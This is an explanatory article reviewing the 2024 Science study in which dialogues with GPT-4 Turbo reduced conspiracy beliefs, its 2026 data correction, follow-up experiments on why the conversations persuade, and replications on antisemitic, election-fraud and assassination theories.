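# Can a conversation with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories? The Costello, Pennycook and Rand study

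## The 2024 experiments and the correction of their data

A conspiracy theory explains an important event as the secret work of a powerful and malevolent group. Examples are the claims that NASA staged the Moon landings in a film studio and that the CIA had John F. Kennedy killed. By some estimates, half of Americans believe at least one such theory. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in the journal Science in September 2024, reported that evidence can shift these beliefs, which psychologists have often treated as the standard example of beliefs that it cannot. After a conversation of about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's leading language models, people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing fell by about 20%, and the drop was still there two months later. The paper's public data turned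 out to contain errors. Science issued an expression of concern in June 2026, and the authors deposited corrected data that September.

The pessimism that the paper challenged rested on a theory about motives. On this view, a conspiracy theory meets a psychological need for control, certainty, security, or the feeling of knowing what others don't. It can also be part of belonging to a group. Someone with these motives will weigh evidence selectively and ignore whatever counts against the theory, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Conspiracy theories are also logically difficult to rebut because, as O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023) point out in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, a believer can take any rebuttal as part of the cover-up and whoever offers it as an accomplice.

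Earlier attempts to change such beliefs had mostly had small effects or none. O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed 25 studies with 7,179 participants and found that only 21 of 48 comparisons showed a change in belief. Factual counterarguments had effects between 0.13 and 0.37 in Cohen's d, which is the size of an effect divided by the standard deviation of the ratings (a measure of their spread). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing* (Orosz, Krekó and colleagues, 2016) describes one of the reviewed experiments, a Hungarian study that tried rational argument, ridicule and empathy on 813 people. Only empathy had no effect. The largest effects in the review, up to d = 1.3, came from warning people about a theory before they encountered it, which can't help those who already believe it. A later meta-analysis, *The effectiveness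 of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, pooled 273 effect sizes from 27,996 people and found a small average effect, which Costello and colleagues give as 0.16 in Hedges' g, a measure similar to d. Very few studies had checked whether any of these changes lasted.

Costello and colleagues suspected that rebuttals often failed to persuade believers because they were not detailed or specific enough. Committed believers often know the details of their theory far better than the people arguing with them. Two people who both think the 9/11 attacks were an inside job may also have different evidence in mind, so a single fixed text may not address either person's evidence. A language model can draw on a lot of information and reply to what each person has written.

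### The procedure

Study 1 ran in January 2024, and Study 2 ran in two waves in February and March. The participants were Americans recruited through Connect, CloudResearch's platform for paid online surveys, with quotas for age, gender, race and ethnicity based on the US census.

Each participant described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible, and then the evidence or events that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one sentence, with instructions not to judge the theory or call it a conspiracy theory. The participant rated that sentence from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The theory in the sentence is the participant's focal belief, and this first rating is the baseline.

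The survey software then randomly assigned about 60% of people to a debunking dialogue, in which the AI argued against the focal belief. The rest had a control dialogue of the same form about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. In the pet dialogue, the AI deliberately took the opposite side, so some people in the control group also faced disagreement. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

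For the debunking dialogue, the researchers gave the model the summary sentence, the participant's rating and the participant's reasons, and told it to "very effectively persuade" the person to stop believing. The reasons served as the opening message, so the AI's first reply was already tailored to the evidence that person had offered. The dialogue ran for three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Many of the AI's replies were hundreds of words long, with headings and lists. Justin Dollman, who tried the chatbot on the researchers' later public website, describes its tone in *Debunkbot Analysis* (2025) as friendly in a generic, customer-service way, and found it somewhat evasive when pressed for particulars. After the last round, the participant rated the same sentence again.

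Study 2 was nearly a repeat of Study 1. The researchers dropped the list of 15 well-known conspiracy theories that participants in Study 1 had rated first, because it might have suggested theories to them. They also gave participants a definition of a conspiracy theory instead of just asking which ones they believed, and disabled pasting so that nobody could paste in answers written by a chatbot.

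### Why only believers, and why a control group

The analysis excluded three groups: people who named no conspiracy theory, or named something GPT-4 Turbo did not classify as one; people who rated their belief in their theory below 50; and people who said the AI's summary misstated their view. This left 72% of those who completed the first set of questions in Study 1 and about 65% in Study 2. All three exclusions depend on answers people gave before the conversation, so they do not compromise the random assignment.

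The cut-off at 50 is a convention. Dollman points out that a fall from 40 to 20 halves a belief just as a fall from 80 to 40 does. But Costello and colleagues wanted to know whether believers change their minds, so they had to leave out people who did not believe.

Keeping only believers can distort a before-and-after comparison, because people's ratings vary from day to day. Someone who wavers around 50 may give 60 today and 45 tomorrow, and the study keeps that person only if the first rating is high. If the whole selected group is asked again, its average will tend to fall even without any persuasion, an effect called regression to the mean. The control group's average falls in the same way, so the researchers could subtract that drop.

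The ratings of the 15 well-known theories in Study 1 illustrate the problem. In the control group, where nobody had argued with participants about any of the theories, average belief across the whole list (minus any item that matched a participant's focal belief) rose by 1.64 points between the first rating and the second. Average belief in the same group fell by 3.32 points when only the theories that each person had at first rated above 50 were counted.

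So results without a control group should be discounted somewhat. Costello and colleagues also recruited a small supplementary sample from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents tend to be less attentive. Belief fell by 11 points among the 101 people they kept, but all of them had the debunking dialogue, so part of that fall may be drift. The public website also lacks a control group. Among its self-selected and mostly well-educated users, Dollman counted 61% who ended less certain of their theory, 23% whose certainty did not change and 17% who ended more certain. There is no way to know how the same people's certainty would have changed after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as pets.

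### The main result

The table gives the effects as Science published them in 2024, with the numbers of participants before and after the correction.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in focal belief beyond the control group's | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Cohen's d | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| Fall after a debunking dialogue | 21.4% | 19.4% |
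| Fall after a control dialogue | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Participants, as first reported | 774 | 1,553 |
| Participants, corrected | 748 | 1,346 |

The "20%" in the headlines is a share of people's starting belief. It does not mean a fall of 20 points on the scale, or that one believer in five gave up the theory. In Study 1, the people who had a debunking dialogue started at an average of 83.55 and fell by 21.4%, or about 17.9 points, to near 65.7. The control group started at 84.06 and fell by 1%, or a little under one point. The difference between the two falls is about 17 points, close to the published 16.8, which comes from a regression that adjusts for each person's starting belief.

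Cohen's d is as high as 1.15 partly because the study kept only belief ratings of 50 and above, which narrowed their spread. Dividing the 16.8-point reduction by 1.15 gives a standard deviation of about 14.6 points, which is small for a scale of 0 to 100. In a sample that included sceptics, where the standard deviation might be 28 points, the same reduction would give d = 0.6. Comparing 1.15 with the 0.16 from earlier research therefore exaggerates the advance. On the other hand, many of the earlier experiments did not select participants for their beliefs, so ratings had less room to fall. The debunking dialogues still look several times stronger than earlier interventions, but the ratio of the two d values is not a good measure of how much stronger.

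In Study 1, most people who had a debunking dialogue still believed their theory afterward, but with less confidence. In this group, 27.4% finished below the midpoint of the scale, against 2.4% of the control group, which is a large difference for eight minutes of conversation. Nearly three quarters of the debunking group still rated their theory at 50 or higher, and the group's average was in the mid-60s, between "uncertain" and "probably true" (75).

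The subject of the theory made little difference. Costello and colleagues sorted the theories into 12 common types and found that belief fell significantly in all but one. Belief that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election fell by 10.6 points relative to the control group, and belief in theories about COVID-19 by 11.8. Among people who endorsed nearly all 15 theories on the list, belief fell by about 9 points.

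The theory's importance to the believer made more difference. Participants rated how important it was to their view of the world from 0 to 8, and the higher the rating, the less their belief fell. At the top of the scale the effect was 5.8 points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 11.4, so it may be close to zero. Few participants gave ratings that high, and the average in Study 2 was about 3.6. The paper is therefore good evidence about people who hold a conspiracy theory as one opinion among others, but weak evidence about people who have built much of their outlook around one. It has no evidence about people active in conspiracy groups, as the authors acknowledge.

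### Two months later, and beyond the one theory

Only Study 1 had follow-ups. The researchers asked its 774 participants to rate their focal belief again after 10 days, when 631 responded, and after two months, when 529 did. Among those who had a debunking dialogue, average belief did not change significantly from its level right after the conversation. The estimated change was 0.6 points at 10 days and 0.03 points at two months. This is probably the paper's most surprising result, since much persuasion fades within days or weeks.

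Dropout was almost equal in the two groups (32% and 31% at two months), and those who left had started with about the same level of belief as those who stayed. The people who left could still have been the ones who had gone back to their old view. As a stricter test, Costello and colleagues assumed that the 14% who missed the follow-up had returned completely to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. The 14% figure fits the first follow-up much better than the second, when nearly a third were missing. By a rough calculation, the average effect at two months would still be around 11 points if everyone missing had gone back completely and everyone present had kept the full 16.8 points.

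The effect also spread to theories that the conversation had not touched. In Study 1, belief in the rest of the 15 well-known theories dropped by an average of 3.05 points after a debunking dialogue, while in the control group it rose by 1.64. For theories that a participant had believed at the start, belief fell by 9.39 points, compared with 3.32 in the control group, and a gap of 5.3 points between the groups remained after two months. This spillover was roughly a third as large as the direct effect on the theory under discussion.

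Whether people would act differently is much less clear. In Study 2, participants who had had a debunking dialogue were more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, and more willing to ignore or argue with people who believed it (standardised effects of 0.39 and 0.42). Intentions to join a protest in support of the theory were low to begin with and fell slightly, but not significantly. Participants reported all these intentions minutes after the conversation. The one attempt to measure behaviour failed. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory to see who would sign, but it often wrote one that a believer would support, such as a call for more government openness about aliens. Crowd workers checked 404 of the petitions, and a majority of raters judged only 199 to oppose the theory, so the researchers discarded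 the measure.

### The correction

In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, awarded the paper its Newcomb Cleveland Prize. The prize goes to the association's most outstanding paper of the year, according to Carnegie Mellon University, where Costello works. In May the authors told the journal about problems with their data, and in June the journal published an expression of concern, as described in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. An expression of concern, unlike a correction or a retraction, warns readers while a question about a paper is still open.

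The notice, which Phelan released for the association in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, describes two faults. The screening rules in the paper did not match those in the published analysis code, and a mistake in the code that merged the data files had added extra rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand had investigated after learning that some of the paper's exact values were hard to reproduce from that dataset. They sent Science a corrected analysis built from the raw data and reported that its results agreed with the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

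An inconsistency in the participant counts was visible earlier, in the accepted manuscript. Costello and colleagues report 774 participants in Study 1 and 1,553 in Study 2, a total of 2,327, but the abstract gives 2,190. The breakdown of Study 2 by gender adds up to only 1,407, which is 1,553 minus the 9.4% who called their summary inaccurate. The 1,553 therefore probably includes people whom the paper's own rule should have removed. Using 1,407 instead gives a total of 2,181, which is still nine fewer than the abstract's figure, so this does not explain the whole discrepancy.

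The corrected data appeared on 29 September 2026 in the public repository Dryad, as a new version of Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. In this version, 2,094 participants pass the screening, and 2,044 of them rated their focal belief both before and after the conversation. The second figure is about 7% lower than the 2,190 participants reported in the original abstract. The revised abstract still reports the reduction of about 20%, its persistence at two months, the spillover and the shift in intentions. The authors also kept the ordinary standard errors of the original code, although the paper had described robust ones. This choice affects the width of the confidence intervals but not the estimated effects.

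The Dryad record does not give corrected values for the point drops in belief, Cohen's d, or the share of people who ended below the midpoint. Costello and colleagues put those details in a correction ledger on another repository, Zenodo, together with the code and replacement supplementary materials. The effect sizes given above are therefore those published in 2024, and the exact figures may change somewhat.

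A large shift in the results seems unlikely, because the errors concern who belonged in the analysis, and random assignment had already decided who talked to the AI about what. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. He also thought that journals should rerun authors' code on their data before accepting a paper, which might well have caught the errors. But the assurance that nothing important changed comes from the authors, and the journal was still checking their work when it issued its notice. It is unclear whether Science has since published a final correction or lifted its expression of concern.

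## Why the conversations change minds: evidence, trust in AI, rapport or measurement

Several features of a debunking dialogue could change someone's mind, including the facts, the courteous tone and the machine's apparent neutrality. The 2024 experiments did not vary these features separately, so they could show that belief fell but not why. The cause matters for how the finding can be used. If the facts change people's minds, a person who had them ready could do as well as an AI, but if people simply defer to machines, an AI with its facts wrong might persuade them just as easily.

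### Four explanations

In 2024, Costello and colleagues favoured the explanation that believers respond to good counterevidence but rarely encounter it. For example, someone who thinks NASA staged the Moon landings may point to the flag, which seems to wave where there is no wind. An AI can reply that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. If this explanation is right, removing the facts and arguments from the conversations should remove most of the reduction in belief, and changing the tone or format should matter little.

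Another possibility is that people defer to the machine. Psychologists call the mental shortcut of assuming that a machine is objective and has no agenda the "machine heuristic". Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, cite studies in which Republican partisans rated news and fact-checks as less biased when they were attributed to an AI. If deference explains the effect, it should shrink when participants know that the AI is meant to change their minds, or when they think a human is writing. People who distrust AI should hardly change their minds.

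According to the rapport explanation, losing an argument to another person is unpleasant, but people don't lose face in front of a chatbot, and it doesn't get annoyed. Deep canvassing is a precedent. Campaigners hold long, respectful conversations with voters, and these have produced unusually durable changes of attitude. If people change their minds because warmth lowers their defences, a sympathetic AI should persuade even without facts, and a debate or a single message should work less well.

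Finally, the fall in belief may come partly from how the researchers measured it. Participants wrote out their reasons just before the first rating, which could have changed that rating. The statement they rated also often included their evidence. A person might lower their rating of "the waving flag shows that NASA staged the landings" after learning that a rod held the flag out, and still believe that NASA staged the landings. If measurement explains part of the fall, the fall should be smaller when people rate their belief before explaining it, or when the statement leaves out their evidence.

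### Removing one feature at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these predictions by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. In Study 1, each of 1,290 believers had one of eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4. The standard version, which closely followed the 2024 procedure, had 333 participants, and the others had between 127 and 164 each.

| Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in focal belief (points) |
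|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 10.9 |
| No facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Inform only | Told the AI to give accurate information, with no instruction to persuade | 11.6 |
| Short | Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Announced aim | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Told participants that they and the AI would debate | 11.9 |
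| General statement | Left participants' evidence out of the rated sentence | 13.3 |
| Early rating | Asked for the first rating before participants elaborated on their reasons | 10.3 |

Only the no-facts version differed clearly from the standard one. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% finished below it after a no-facts dialogue, compared with 16.5% after a standard one. The short version cut the AI's output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588 without weakening the effect, and the no-facts AI wrote more than that, 829 words on average, so the amount of text does not explain the effect.

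Unlike Study 1, Study 2 had a control group. It had 903 participants and used GPT-5.2, a much newer model. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a standard dialogue and by 1.4 after a control dialogue, which suggests that regression to the mean explains very little of the fall. A third group read a single AI message tailored to their own reasons for believing, and could not reply. Their belief fell by 11.8 points. Relative to the control group, the single message kept an estimated 79% of the full effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%, so the back-and-forth may account for about a fifth of the effect or none of it. Neither study tested an untailored rebuttal, so these experiments don't show how much tailoring contributes.

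Neither change to the rating procedure reduced the fall in belief, which is evidence against the measurement explanation. Participants may still have lowered their ratings because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to, which those changes would not prevent. But announcing the AI's aim made that wish as plain as possible, and the fall was if anything slightly smaller. The fall also persisted for two months in the 2024 experiments, which counts against mere politeness.

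The other null results need more caution. With groups of this size, Study 1 could reliably detect only differences of about 6 to 7 points, or 53% to 63% of the standard effect, so it would probably have missed a feature responsible for a quarter of the effect. The average across the six versions that kept the evidence is more informative. Belief fell by 0.6 points more than in the standard version, with a confidence interval from 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more. But helpful and harmful features could cancel out in that average, and Costello and colleagues did not remove several features at once.

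### Rapport against facts

Two of the versions happen to allow a comparison between rapport and facts. To see what the AI had done in each version, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o, rate the AI's first message in every conversation for 16 persuasion strategies, which they grouped into five families. One family covers rapport (showing respect and patience, finding common ground and attending to feelings), and another covers factual and logical rebuttal.

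The no-facts AI scored almost exactly as high on rapport as the standard AI, but 1.9 standard deviations lower on rebuttal. The inform-only AI scored about as high as the standard AI on rebuttal, but 1.4 standard deviations lower on rapport. Belief fell by 11.6 points in the inform-only version and only 3.8 in the no-facts version, the opposite of what should have happened if rapport were the main cause.

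In transcripts where the AI tried to persuade people without facts, it told a believer in the Illuminati that the world is more like a "messy, bustling marketplace" than an organised play. It asked someone who thought the US government was behind the 9/11 attacks to imagine the grief of the victims' families. That person's belief rating was 60 both before and after the conversation.

However, the instruction removed more than facts. It also banned critical thinking, alternative explanations and every other kind of reasoned argument, while requiring the AI to make clear that it thought the theory false. Some of the lost effect may be due to annoyance at being told you're wrong without being told why. About 24% of the participants who explained their reaction to the no-facts AI complained that it was off topic or superficial, compared with 4% in the other versions. On the other hand, the AI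 still reasoned a little, as when it asked a participant to consider how hard it would be for a global group to keep a secret for centuries. A dialogue with no argument at all might have reduced belief by even less than 3.8 points.

Belief fell about 4.9 points more in conversations rated one standard deviation higher on factual and logical rebuttal, and 3.2 points more in those that leaned more on sources and experts. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear relation to the size of the fall. This is weaker evidence than the experimental comparison, because nobody assigned strategies to conversations at random. For example, someone with a vague theory may give the AI less to rebut and also be harder to persuade.

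"Facts" is an imprecise description of what changed people's minds. When Costello and colleagues had a model extract every factual claim from 1,963 conversations, the number of specific, checkable claims was unrelated to how far belief fell. Belief fell somewhat more when more of the claims concerned what would have to happen for the theory to be true, such as thousands of people keeping a faked Moon landing secret for over 50 years, and less when more of them were moral or political. A few relevant points and a good argument may persuade people more than a long list of details, which would also explain why the short version worked.

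Participants' own accounts also suggest that the evidence changed their minds. People whose belief had fallen mostly credited the AI's evidence and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Those whose belief had not changed often complained of shallow answers and missing sources, or said that they did not trust AI. But people are not very reliable judges of why they changed their minds. Participants were also asked what they had found persuasive about the AI's comments, and that wording encourages answers about content.

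### Does it matter that the speaker is an AI?

Telling participants the AI's aim is only a weak test of the trust explanation, because the same instructions still described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental". A better test is to have an AI write all the messages but tell some participants that they are talking to a person. Two experiments did this and got different results.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, but GPT-4o wrote the replies in both cases. Among the 506 people who discussed a conspiracy theory, belief fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the labels. Giving the model a more human tone made no difference either. The study's weakness is that the researchers never said the expert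 was human. In comments at the end, 45% of the people given the expert label clearly described a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. However, the change in belief did not differ significantly between those who thought the expert was human and those who suspected an AI.

Ballot and colleagues took more care over the deception. Their 554 participants, from Britain and the United States, discussed conspiracy theories about COVID-19 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers told one group that they were talking to an AI, and another that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. They added delays and occasional spelling mistakes, and ran the study only during office hours. Belief fell by about 7 points in the group told they were talking to an AI and 13 points in the group told they were talking to a person,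 while it rose by 0.8 points in the control group. Relative to the control group, the effects were 7.9 points (d = 0.63) and 13.8 points (d = 0.87), respectively.

Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest two reasons why their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues. First, people are more averse to algorithms when their health is at stake, and they may pay more attention to who is speaking when a question matters to them personally. Second, disappointing experiences with chatbots, critical news coverage and worries about manipulation may have made people warier of AI since the earlier experiment. Participants in Ballot and colleagues' study rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, and in a statistical analysis this perception accounted for 3.9 of the 5.9 points between the labels. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, and people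 may well think better of someone who has just changed their minds.

Another possible reason is that Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human. Those left under the human label may have been more trusting in general, and so easier to persuade. The excluded people were similar to the rest in age, education and starting beliefs, which is reassuring, but those traits are weak evidence of how gullible someone is.

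If the conversations work because people trust AI, labelling the speaker as an AI should make them more persuasive. Neither of the two experiments found that it did, though their results differ on whether a human label helps. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* describes another experiment in which people became less certain of most false or unsupported beliefs, whether the researchers called the speaker ChatGPT, a human expert or a layperson. The exceptions were beliefs about the causes of climate change and the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

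Trust in AI makes some difference. Costello and colleagues pooled the two 2024 experiments with their new Study 2, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI beforehand. Compared with a control dialogue, a debunking dialogue reduced belief by 10.7 points among people one standard deviation below average in trust, and by 17.4 points among people one standard deviation above. This is compatible with the counterevidence explanation, because hardly anyone can check a claim about the temperature of burning steel during an eight-minute chat, so a fact works as evidence only for someone willing to take the AI's word for it. But deference cannot explain the whole effect, since belief still fell by more than 10 points among people with little trust in AI.

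### Do the results refute the needs-based view?

Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) give the classic statement of the opposing view in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories*. They group the needs for certainty, control and belonging as epistemic, existential and social motives. A good deal of evidence links these needs to conspiracy belief. In the experiments they review, people became more inclined to believe conspiracy theories when they felt unable to control events, and less inclined when researchers had affirmed their sense of control. A later review, *Contemporary trends in psychological research on conspiracy beliefs*, reports that belief is associated with intolerance of uncertainty and the need for control, though some findings on the need for a definite answer conflict.

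The claim that conspiracy believers are more or less impervious to evidence is hard to maintain. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 7.3 points more than in the control group even among people who said that most or all of those close to them shared the theory. It fell about as much among people who had already heard many counterarguments as among people who had not. A follow-up to the first 2024 experiment measured actively open-minded thinking, or how strongly people agreed that beliefs should change in response to evidence. The effect was 3.7 points larger for each standard deviation increase on that scale. Participants answered these questions about 12 days after the conversation, so it may have influenced their answers, but the debunking and control groups had nearly the same average score.

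Defenders of the needs-based view can fairly reply that it mainly explains why people adopt conspiracy theories, and that what leads someone to adopt a belief need not be what would make them drop it. A person who turned to a theory because they felt powerless may still give it up when the facts go against it. Douglas and colleagues also count the desire for accuracy among the epistemic motives, so an AI that offers a clearer account of what happened may be meeting a need. They found little evidence that conspiracy theories satisfy people's needs, and described them as perhaps "more appealing than satisfying", so it would not be surprising if people could give them up.

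Daniel Toribio-Flórez, a psychologist at the University of Kent, defended the needs-based models in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversing with a chatbot helps to reduce beliefs in conspiracy theories* (2024). He pointed out that the effect was smaller among people whose theory mattered more to them, and that someone who goes from 95% to 85% certainty now has a doubt but still believes. Newer data give his view some support. In Study 2 of *Just the Facts*, the effect was 9.8 points for theories that people called very or extremely important to them and 14.7 for the rest. That difference was not statistically significant, but the same pattern was significant in the second 2024 experiment.

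People who lose confidence in one conspiracy theory may also remain inclined to believe others. *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, a three-year New Zealand study, suggests that people may have a general tendency to think that malevolent groups conspire. It cites earlier research in which differences between people accounted for 91% of the variation in conspiracy belief across seven monthly surveys, while changes in the same person over time accounted for very little. The spillover to other theories in the 2024 experiments suggests that a debunking dialogue weakens this general tendency a little, but much less than the belief it addresses.

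The debunking experiments recruited from survey panels, so they may have missed the people with the strongest need for belonging and a sense of control. Douglas and colleagues noted in 2017 that most experiments used students and survey panels, who are mostly not the alienated or powerless people for whom a conspiracy theory might meet those needs.

*Just the Facts* also didn't test the needs-based view directly. The no-facts AI often acknowledged the feelings behind a belief, but a few sympathetic paragraphs can't give anyone more control over their life or a group to belong to. A fairer test would measure how powerless, uncertain or isolated people feel before the conversation. If their beliefs depend on those needs, the effect should be smaller or wear off sooner among the people who feel them most.

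## Replications and extensions to other beliefs and people

The 2024 results can be interpreted in two ways. The effect may be general, so that good counterevidence will weaken almost any false belief that people hold for reasons they can state. Or it may be largely confined to cooperative people who take online surveys for money and have little at stake in the theory they name. Two experiments on an American survey panel can't show which interpretation is right. Better tests would involve beliefs tied to prejudice or political party, people strongly inclined to believe in conspiracies, and people who aren't paid to talk to a chatbot.

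Costello and colleagues replicated the basic result with GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and Ballot and colleagues replicated it with Claude for theories about COVID-19. Costello, Pennycook and Rand have also worked with others to extend the method to harder cases. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, tested it in January 2025 on theories about Jews. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it on theories only days old, after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-wrote both papers, and all the participants were American adults recruited through CloudResearch.

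| | Antisemitic theories | Attempt on Trump | Killing of Kirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers in the analysis | 1,224 | 472 | 1,042 |
| AI model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Fall in focal belief beyond an unrelated chat | 13.1 points | 7.0 points | 7.5 points |
| Cohen's d | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Second comparison group | Warning without arguments | List of 15 facts | List of 15 facts |
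| Fall beyond the second comparison group | 9.3 points | 5.6 points | 6.5 points |
| Follow-up | 35 to 44 days, same belief | Two months, a new event | One month, a new event and other theories |

### Beliefs tied to prejudice and party

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice, so they look like a hard case for the first reading. Rabb and colleagues showed people six of them, including the claims that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events and that the evidence for the Holocaust is exaggerated. About half of the 2,432 people in the initial sample rated at least one above 50 on the 0 to 100 scale. These people then described in their own words the theory they had rated highest and gave their evidence for it.

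One comparison group chatted with the AI about working from home. Another had the same chat and then read a message saying that an AI had judged their belief to be a conspiracy theory and that such theories are dangerous. This warning reduced belief by about 4 points, while the debunking dialogue reduced it by 13.1 points. The dialogue's effect was within the range found in the 2024 experiments, and the pattern was the same for each of the six theories. Because the warning told participants what the researchers thought of their belief, a wish to please the researchers can explain only a small part of the dialogue's effect.

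It is less clear that the participants were deeply committed. The theories have a long history, but a person could qualify for the experiment by rating one survey statement above 50. Only 266 of the 1,224 participants reported a negative view of Jews, meaning a rating below the midpoint of a separate scale from very unfavourable to very favourable.

Across the whole sample, the debunking dialogue did not significantly change attitudes towards Jews. Among the 266 participants who began with an unfavourable view, it raised ratings of Jews by 7.3 points, or about 25%, compared with the unrelated chat. Since the AI mostly argued about facts, this suggests that false beliefs sustain some of the prejudice, and not only the other way round.

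The effects faded somewhat. In the debunking group, average belief in the theory fell from 82.3 before the conversation to 67.4 just after it, then rose to 70.3 about five weeks later. The group thus kept about four fifths of its initial drop, but belief in the control group had also fallen by then, and Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the immediate effect remained, both for belief and for attitudes among participants who were initially unfavourable. When they compared the groups directly at the follow-up, the difference in belief was still significant but the difference in attitudes was not. In the first 2024 experiment, by contrast, the effect did not measurably decay over two months.

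Hopkins, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied a belief tied to party loyalty instead of prejudice. Their paper in *Dialogues on Democracy* reports two experiments, run before the 2024 election, with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. The participants came from Lucid, the supplier with the less attentive respondents, so the effect does not seem to depend on an unusually diligent panel.

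Hopkins and colleagues compared two kinds of debunking dialogue, one tailored to information and the other to values. Both reduced confidence in the fraud claims more than a control dialogue or a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and the two did not differ significantly. In both, the AI fact-checked the participant's specific claim, so the comparison suggests that tailoring to values adds little to fact-checking. It can't show whether an appeal to values would work without fact-checking.

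### Theories that are still forming

If debunking dialogues work by supplying counterevidence, they should work less well on conspiracy theories about the assassination attempt on Trump than on those about the Moon landings, where an AI can draw on decades of rebuttals. In the days after the attempt, almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives. He had left no manifesto, and his traces online were sparse and contradictory. Within a week, half of Americans in a representative survey had heard that the attempt was staged, and 11% believed it.

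The conversations reduced belief by about 7 points, roughly half the effect seen for older theories, but the samples differ. Costello, Rabb and colleagues did not require a starting rating of at least 50. Instead, they had GPT-4o classify whether people's written answers were conspiratorial, and kept those classified as "maybe" as well as "yes". Some participants were therefore close to undecided, so their ratings had less room to fall. The researchers also counted anyone who quit during the experiment as unchanged, which lowers the estimate slightly.

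With few facts available about the gunman, the AI used logic and evidence in a smaller share of its sentences than in dialogues about classic theories. A larger share urged caution while little was known, recommended credible sources or asked questions such as what evidence would count against the participant's suspicion. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the AI's arguments in those dialogues resembled the ones it used against classic theories. The experiments show that a debunking dialogue can have some effect without a large stock of ready-made rebuttals, but they do not show which strategies worked, because the researchers did not vary the strategies at random.

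The AI can also be wrong about recent events. In 34 of the Kirk conversations, seven of them with people who counted as believers, it wrongly denied that Kirk had been murdered. The researchers kept these conversations in the analysis, but leaving them out made no substantial difference to the immediate effects.

According to an earlier abstract of the study, which covered only the attempt on Trump, treated participants were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about a second attempt on his life two months later. The follow-up included 270 of the original believers. The odds of thinking the truth would be hidden from most people were about half as high in the debunking group. This is a large difference, but halving the odds is not the same as halving the probability.

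The larger Kirk experiment did not reproduce this result. About a month later, 872 believers answered questions about an attack on a Latter-day Saint church in Michigan, and the debunking group was not significantly less conspiratorial about it (a difference of 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from 3.3 points lower to 2.4 points higher). The group's belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for which participants had returned. The 2026 paper calls the evidence for carry-over suggestive. The carry-over may be real, but the Trump result alone probably overstates it.

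### Confidence in a theory and a conspiratorial outlook

The dialogues appear to reduce belief among firm believers, not only among waverers. Among the Republicans in *Dialogues on Democracy*, the strongest election deniers showed the largest falls in belief. Starting belief made no significant difference in the Trump experiment, and in the Kirk experiment the dialogue worked somewhat better on people who began with more confidence. This doesn't prove that firm believers are easier to persuade, because people who start high have more room to fall.

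A generally conspiratorial outlook seems to matter more. In the study of antisemitic theories, the effect was smaller among the quarter of participants with the highest average belief across all six theories, and among those with the least favourable views of Jews. The 2024 experiments showed a similar pattern. Someone can be 95% sure that the CIA killed Kennedy even if few of their other beliefs depend on it. A person who attributes most events to hidden groups has many other beliefs that make the theory seem plausible, and a short conversation doesn't address most of them.

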